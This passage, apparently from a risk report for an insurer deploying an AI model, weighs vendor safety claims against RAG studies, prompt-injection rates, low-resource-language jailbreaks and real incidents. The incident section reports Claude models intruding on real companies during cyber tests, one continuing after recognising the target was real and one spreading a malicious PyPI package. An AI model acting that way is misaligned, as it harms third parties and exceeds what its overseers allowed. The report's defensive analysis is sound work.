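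Gringras is also the sole author and built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Gringras has published the code and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

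Agents that take actions may be more sensitive to their scaffolds than models that only answer questions. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for agents in physical settings, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Gringras also cites Agent-SafetyBench, which tested 16 models on 2,000 cases. None behaved safely more than 60% of the time.

### Retrieved documents

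The insurer's assistant has to quote policy wordings that may not have been in the model's training data. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches the company's documents for passages that match the customer's question and adds the best ones to the model's input before the model answers. Companies use RAG to keep answers current and close to the source.

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study done partly at Bloomberg, compared eleven models with and without retrieval. It found that retrieval can make a model less safe, and that even a safe model working from safe documents can produce an unsafe answer. An insurer that checks its document library for harmful content therefore removes only part of the risk.

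For example, someone might ask an insurer's model how to make an old leak look like a sudden burst. The model may refuse if it has only the question. Its input might also include the insurer's claims manual, which is harmless when a claims assessor uses it but explains how assessors tell the two apart. If the model is also instructed to answer from the documents, it might use that passage to help.

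An and colleagues also found that existing red-teaming methods were less effective on models with retrieval than on models without it. A tester who relies on those methods could therefore find few failures in a system that retrieval has made less safe. If a standard attack tool finds no failures, that is weaker evidence of safety for the insurer's assistant than for the model without retrieval.

The eleven models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Researchers were still working out how to measure it in September 2026, when *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) appeared. Gringras deliberately left out retrieval because, if the scaffold had also fetched documents, it would have been impossible to tell what caused a drop in safety. The insurer can measure the effect itself by sending the same harmful requests once with document search on and once with it off, then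 comparing the failures.

### Tools and hidden instructions

A document can also contain instructions from an outsider. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed to prompt injection if it can read private data and act for its user. It measured how often such attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in different kinds of work, which it calls surfaces. The extra safeguards in the table are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

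| Surface | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

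Counting successful attacks by attempt gives a very different impression from counting them by scenario. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The older coding attacker failed in more than nine out of ten attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anyone can write to an insurer's service address as often as they like, so the insurer should pay attention to the count by scenario. But Anthropic describes the coding tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may expose them. The 56.87% figure comes from a stress test and does not predict how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use.

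The coding figures also describe an older model more than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier repeatedly flagged requests and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of those that got a valid response in the first coding test. Opus 4.8's failure rate was 9.77%. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a fallback to an older model. A buyer that sets up the fallback therefore takes on the older model's weaknesses. This should matter less for customer service than for software development, since fewer than 10% of tool-use and computer-use runs in an outside benchmark triggered a fallback.

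That benchmark came from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. With up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the tool-use cases. Coding was by far the weakest surface in the first set of tests and nearly the strongest in this one, because the attacks were different. The insurer could not conclude from either result that one kind of work is safe in general. The tool-use result is encouraging and the closest to the insurer's plan, but Gray Swan did not test the insurer's tools or its customers' attachments.

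Which model is safest also depends on the kind of work the agent does. The older coding attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts, far less often than against Fable 5.1. In computer use, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 2.25% of attempts, far more often than attacks on Fable 5.1. The ranking also varies by type of work when the user is malicious. Without production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% when operating a computer, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and 93.8%. A buyer choosing between these two models would need to know which job the agent will do to judge which is safer.

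The columns with extra safeguards may not apply to the insurer. Anthropic runs the probes across many of its own products. It ran the browser test in one of them, Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on, and switched them off only for comparison. An agent that the insurer builds on the API could correspond to either column, so the insurer should ask whether the probes cover its traffic. The perfect browser score also comes from only 110 scenarios, which were used for 1,100 attempts. If the scenarios are independent, the rule of three means that a failure rate of up to about 2.7% is still compatible with that score.

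Anthropic's earlier cards included some runs of Claude 5 models that Gray Swan had mislabeled "without thinking". The API's default setting had changed, so the models had reasoned before answering. For Opus 5 in computer use, the corrected figures are 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. If the insurer tests one setting and its developers later launch with another, its results could be wrong by as much. It should set such options explicitly and record them with each test.

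### Languages and specialist subjects

Anthropic's main test of harmful requests did not include Spanish. The best-known warning about untested languages is *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with relatively little text for a model to learn from, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave usable help with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. The gap was much smaller for widely used languages.

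GPT-4 is out of date, and labs have had three years to work on the problem. Spanish is also one of the languages that models handle best, so the insurer has no particular reason to expect much worse results in Spanish. It should be more careful if it later adds Haitian Creole or Hmong. It would also need someone who reads the language to check the grader, since a model that answers poorly in Haitian Creole may also grade answers poorly in it.

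General safety tests may also miss the mistakes that matter in a specialist field. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), also at Bloomberg, listed content risks specific to financial services. They tested existing open-source guardrails, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, on examples collected by red-teaming. The guardrails missed most of the risks on the list. Similarly, a filter for hatred or violence is not designed to stop the insurer's assistant from wrongly telling a customer "Yes, your policy covers that", which could be a very expensive mistake.

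A model's answer to a health question can depend on who is asking. Gringras cites the IatroBench test, which presented the same clinical case as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. All five models that allowed the comparison gave the patient less information. A health insurer that tested its assistant with questions written by its medical staff could therefore see fuller answers than its customers get.

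### The same model in a chat product and through the API

Questions about voting are a good stand-in for questions about insurance cover. As States United's *AI and Elections* report explains, registration deadlines and postal ballot procedures vary by state and county and change with every election, so an answer can be wrong because it applies to a different place or year. The wording of insurance policies varies and changes in much the same way.

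A lab's election scores may not cover factual errors about voting. For its September card, Anthropic sent the model 300 harmful and 300 harmless election requests. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 99.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. The test shows whether the model will help somebody deceive voters, not whether it knows the registration deadline in a particular county. A buyer who saw "election integrity" in the contents list could easily assume the test covered both.

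Tests that do check the facts have produced very different results, partly because they count different things. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), a study by Forum AI in May found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four chatbots. When the study also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed. States United found that answers had become technically accurate but were often incomplete or failed to send voters to official sources. An insurer also has to decide what counts as a failure before it tests anything. For example, it has to decide whether an answer passes if it states the flood exclusion correctly but leaves out the deadline for reporting a claim.

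Suppose a tester publishes a high error rate for one lab's model on voting questions. The lab replies that the tester used the API, where some of the chat product's safeguards may have been inactive. The tester answers that the chat product gave similar results. The two accounts would have different consequences for a company that buys through the API.

If the lab is right, an API customer might get similarly poor results. The chat product would have protections that the API lacks, and the insurer would have to build its own, for example by searching current documents before every answer or sending customers to an official page. A good experience with the chat product would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would perform through the API. The September card shows such a gap between the two for harmful requests.

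If the tester is right, the safeguards made little difference to this kind of error, and copying them into the insurer's system prompt would not help much either. The insurer would have to address the cause, which is that the model is unreliable on recent local facts. It would need to supply those facts itself, in dated documents, and have the assistant hand over to an employee when the search finds nothing current.

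Both accounts could be partly true, since "comparable" leaves room for some difference. The insurer can test which one fits its own product by asking the same few hundred coverage questions on the bare API, then with its system prompt, then with both the system prompt and document search. If the system prompt removes most of the errors, the insurer should concentrate on the prompt's wording. If only document search removes them, keeping the policy library up to date matters more than the prompt.

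## What deployment incidents show

The insurer worries most that an assistant will tell a customer the wrong thing about what the company will pay. A Canadian tribunal has already ruled on a mistake of this kind. That ruling, an enforcement case from Texas and several post-mortems from 2026 give some idea of how deployments fail, what the vendor had said beforehand and who bore the loss.

### A wrong answer about a refund

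In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within days, but did not get the reduced fare. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

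In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal member saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

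The vendor's documentation played no known part. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The ruling is therefore evidence about who is liable for a wrong answer rather than about how language models fail. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with passengers but did not give the tribunal the relevant terms, so the tribunal never decided whether written terms could override the chatbot's answer. That question matters to the insurer, which would certainly produce its policy wording and might fare better than Air Canada did.

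Air Canada could have checked for this error easily. An employee who knew the refund rules could have asked the chatbot about applying after a trip and compared its answer with the linked page. A handful of such questions would have revealed the error if the chatbot made it regularly.

### An error rate that hospitals could hardly confirm

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries in hospitals' patient records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries for all its clients. Pieces advertised a hallucination rate below 0.001% for "critical" errors and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal, so a hospital needed to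 know how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe" to interpret either figure.

In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise about its future conduct. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the company must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years, although Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general can end it after one. Pieces denies wrongdoing, stands by its error rate, and told Healthcare Dive that the agreement was not a financial settlement. No court decided whether the figures were true, and the agreement did not establish that any hospital or patient had suffered a loss. There is also no documentation of how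 much the hospitals relied on the figures when they bought the software.

A hospital would have struggled to confirm that the rate of severe errors was below the advertised limit of one in 100,000. If its doctors checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe error, the rule of three would support only a rate below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the limit. To support the limit, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error. But a single severe error among the 1,000 summaries would have cast serious doubt on the claim, because the chance of finding any would be only about 1% if the true rate were one in 100,000. A buyer's small test can therefore provide evidence against a very strong claim, provided that the buyer and the vendor agree on what counts as severe.

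Confirming the error rate requires access to summaries from many hospitals, which the vendor or an auditor could have. The agreement allows for outside substantiation, but an audit would be of little use without a clear definition of the errors.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations while working in or with an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing partner.

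The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network to find hidden information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs involved, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this did not cause it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. An unreleased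 research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

These models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring used in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so by its account the incidents do not contradict its claims about those products. Anthropic and Irregular had both assumed that the test environment was closed, and neither had checked every route out of it. The affected organisations had no part in the tests, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised to monitor test runs continuously and check its testing vendors more rigorously.

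An insurer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its developers might tell the assistant that it is working with sample records when it is connected to the live policy database. If the assistant can change records, a practice run could alter a real customer's policy. The developers have to check the connection and give the assistant credentials that work only on test data.

In the same month, agents in a routine cyber test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took what AISI's *Incident Report* describes as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do in the hands of an attacker. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports 19 actions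 in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those totals do not show which model is safer unless the two had a similar number of runs and similar tasks.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the AISI test, agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs. The assessment and the test used different tasks and permissions, so both results could be accurate. There is no sign that AISI relied on Anthropic's claim when it designed the test. A company that relied on Anthropic's claim to give a similar agent free access to the internet would be applying it to conditions in which the agents sometimes behaved much worse.

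### A safeguard that missed some of the traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report.

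The gap did not make any buyer's product less safe, because it did not affect customers' chats. It does show that a claim such as "this model has a safeguard" may hold for only some of the routes to the model. No customer could have found the gap by testing its own product, because the gap was in traffic the customer never saw. An auditor with access to Anthropic's systems could have checked for it by comparing the list of safeguards with the list of routes.

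The insurer can ask its supplier a narrower version of the question. If it uses the model through a cloud company, it should ask in writing which of the safeguards in the system card apply to that service. A software vendor that uses the model in a contact-centre product may need to ask its own supplier before it can answer.

### A risk rating that changed after the sale

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models during 2026. Its April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report raised the rating to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The September card for Fable 5.1 kept the rating at "low rather than very low".

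Anthropic says in the card that it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain of its own assessment, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. The models that customers were already using did not become more dangerous in August. METR's reviewers also judged the risk low, but with less confidence than Anthropic. Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low", so a buyer cannot calculate how much the assessed risk changed.

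The new rating alone is not a reason to withdraw a customer service assistant that can only read policy records. A company that runs agents with internet access, broad credentials and little supervision has more reason to act, because the incidents behind the new rating involved agents with that kind of freedom. It should review what its agents can reach, without waiting for Anthropic to revise the rating again. There is no public record of a company changing its own product because of the new rating.

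On August 31, Anthropic followed up on both sets of incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), saying that it was analysing them in depth and planned to work with METR on an independent review. A buyer that had filed the July post would therefore have had to update its records a month later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most disruptive change for customers came on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

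Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order. Anthropic had said at launch that the model's safeguards were strong but that some ways around them probably existed. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic later learned that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same, so the finding did not contradict its claims.

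Some deploying companies had to act at once. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on the day of release, and suspended the model across all Copilot products on June 12. It kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 available. A company that already offered several models could continue more easily than one that had built and tested a product around Fable 5 alone. If the insurer's assistant had depended on Fable 5 and handled 40,000 conversations a month, the suspension would have affected about 25,000 of them.

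The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access resumed on July 1. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the change, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services waited longer than those who bought directly, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Cybersecurity News reports that the Department of Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

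When the service returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, which sent more of them to Opus 4.8. A software company that had tested its coding agent on June 10 would have needed to test it again in July, even though the model's name was the same. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic, not the buyer, sets the scope and sensitivity of these guardrails.

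A system card would not have helped customers foresee the suspension, which depended on a government's judgement about national security. They could lose access to the product even if every safety claim in the card was true. The contract also gave them limited protection, since Anthropic supplies the service "as is" under its standard terms.

The research firm Gartner advised affected companies to choose a replacement model for each task based on its risk, instead of accepting Anthropic's default fallback. It also told them to pause work where weaker answers or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. This advice does not show what most customers did, but it suits the insurer's situation well. Before launch, the insurer could test a second model with the same coverage questions and difficult conversations. If the second model passed only the general questions, the insurer could limit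 the assistant to those during an interruption and send coverage questions to employees.

Buying the second model from another lab would reduce the danger but might not remove it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, to vetted partners. An older model may be a more dependable backup than another lab's latest one.

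Smaller interruptions are probably more common than government orders. On July 16, Copilot users got more errors than usual with Fable 5 for four and a half hours because of a fault at the model's supplier. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 30.85%. Users could avoid the problem by choosing another model. The same backup plan would work for the insurer in an outage like this or after a government order.

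### A new rule on stored data

Fable 5 also came with a new requirement that Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. From June 9, this applied even to business customers who had arrangements for Anthropic to keep none of that data, including those who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The terms for other models did not change.

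The next day, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new requirement, according to a Verge report cited by Reuters. The company was concerned about customer data and confidential information. This is one of the few documented cases of a large buyer restricting a model because of a vendor's new terms, although the account comes from unnamed sources.

A measure that protects the public can create a risk for the buyer. Retaining conversations helps Anthropic find attackers, but it also keeps medical details that an insurer submits on another company's systems for a month. An insurer that had approved an earlier Claude model because it understood that Anthropic stored nothing could not rely on that approval for Fable 5. Customers could learn this from Anthropic's documents, but only if they read them again for the new model.

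Anthropic then dropped its data retention requirement, saying it was responding to customer feedback. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a replacement system, due in phases from the autumn, that keeps the data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention. A single regional insurer probably could not have obtained this change alone, but it may benefit from the pressure that larger buyers applied.

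### Sorting the cases by cause

The seven cases fall into four groups by main cause. The table also gives the view of reliance that each case supports most.

| Case | Main cause | View it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces's error rates | A false claim, according to Texas; Pieces denies it | Independent check |
| AISI's cyber tests | Behaviour outside the conditions of the vendor's claim | Testing one's own system |
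| Anthropic's contractor chats | A safeguard that did not cover one route to the model | Independent check |
| Fable 5's retention rule | An earlier data promise that did not cover the new model | Reliance on the vendor's documents |
| Fable 5's suspension | A risk that no safety document addressed | None of the three |
| Air Canada's chatbot | The company's own controls | Testing one's own system |
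| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | The company's own controls | Testing one's own system |

One case concerns an allegedly false claim. In three, a claim or promise held under some conditions but did not apply under others. One involved a risk that the safety documents did not cover, and in two the deploying organisation's controls failed. Three cases support testing, two support an independent check, and one supports reading the vendor's documents carefully.

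The totals are too close to decide between the three views. AISI is an outside examiner, so its incident could also count in favour of independent checks, and moving that one case would put them ahead. The Irregular case counts against independent checks and shows that independent testers need supervision too, because an outside partner's environment was part of the problem and the partner did not notice.

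The cases also differ in how relevant they are to an ordinary buyer. Air Canada's is the closest to the insurer's plan, but it may not have involved a language model. The best-documented failures of frontier models occurred in cybersecurity tests, where the models had instructions to attack. None of the seven shows that a buyer suffered a loss because a lab's published refusal rate failed to hold in the buyer's product. Experiments show that this can happen, but these incidents do not show how often it does or what it costs.

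### Why the public record is a poor guide to frequency

Air Canada's mistake became public because Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued an $880 claim for more than a year. Most customers would probably have given up, and many would never have learned that the answer was wrong. If one in every 100 wrong answers led to a claim, as the underwriter assumes, the insurer would face only about five claims a year, and most would end in a private settlement or a refusal rather than a published ruling.

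Companies also differ in what they disclose. Five of the seven cases involve Anthropic's models or services, partly because Anthropic published detailed accounts of its own failures. A lab that searched less thoroughly for failures, or published less about them, would appear safer in a list like this one. A buyer that compared vendors by number of incidents could penalise the one that disclosed the most.

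Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first scan had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Those transcripts showed one more intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

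Nobody counts the deployments in which nothing went wrong, so the number of incidents cannot be turned into a failure rate for business use. The cybersecurity tests do have totals, but their rates are not comparable with each other. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, used different tasks and counted a wider range of actions, so the gap does not measure how much more dangerous one organisation's agents were than the other's.

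The causes are also often disputed. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had misinformed the models. That explanation fits the research model that stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after identifying a real system. Both the faulty connection and the model's behaviour were necessary for the harm, and choosing a different main cause would change the table.

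Public databases do not resolve such disputes. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments, which matches Anthropic's explanation. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Such entries help a risk team find cases, but the team should read the ruling or post-mortem before drawing a conclusion.

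The insurer can collect better evidence about its own assistant by recording every wrong answer that employees or customers find, including those that cost nothing, along with the configuration in use and the number of conversations that month. It still needs the random sample that claims staff grade, because this record includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.
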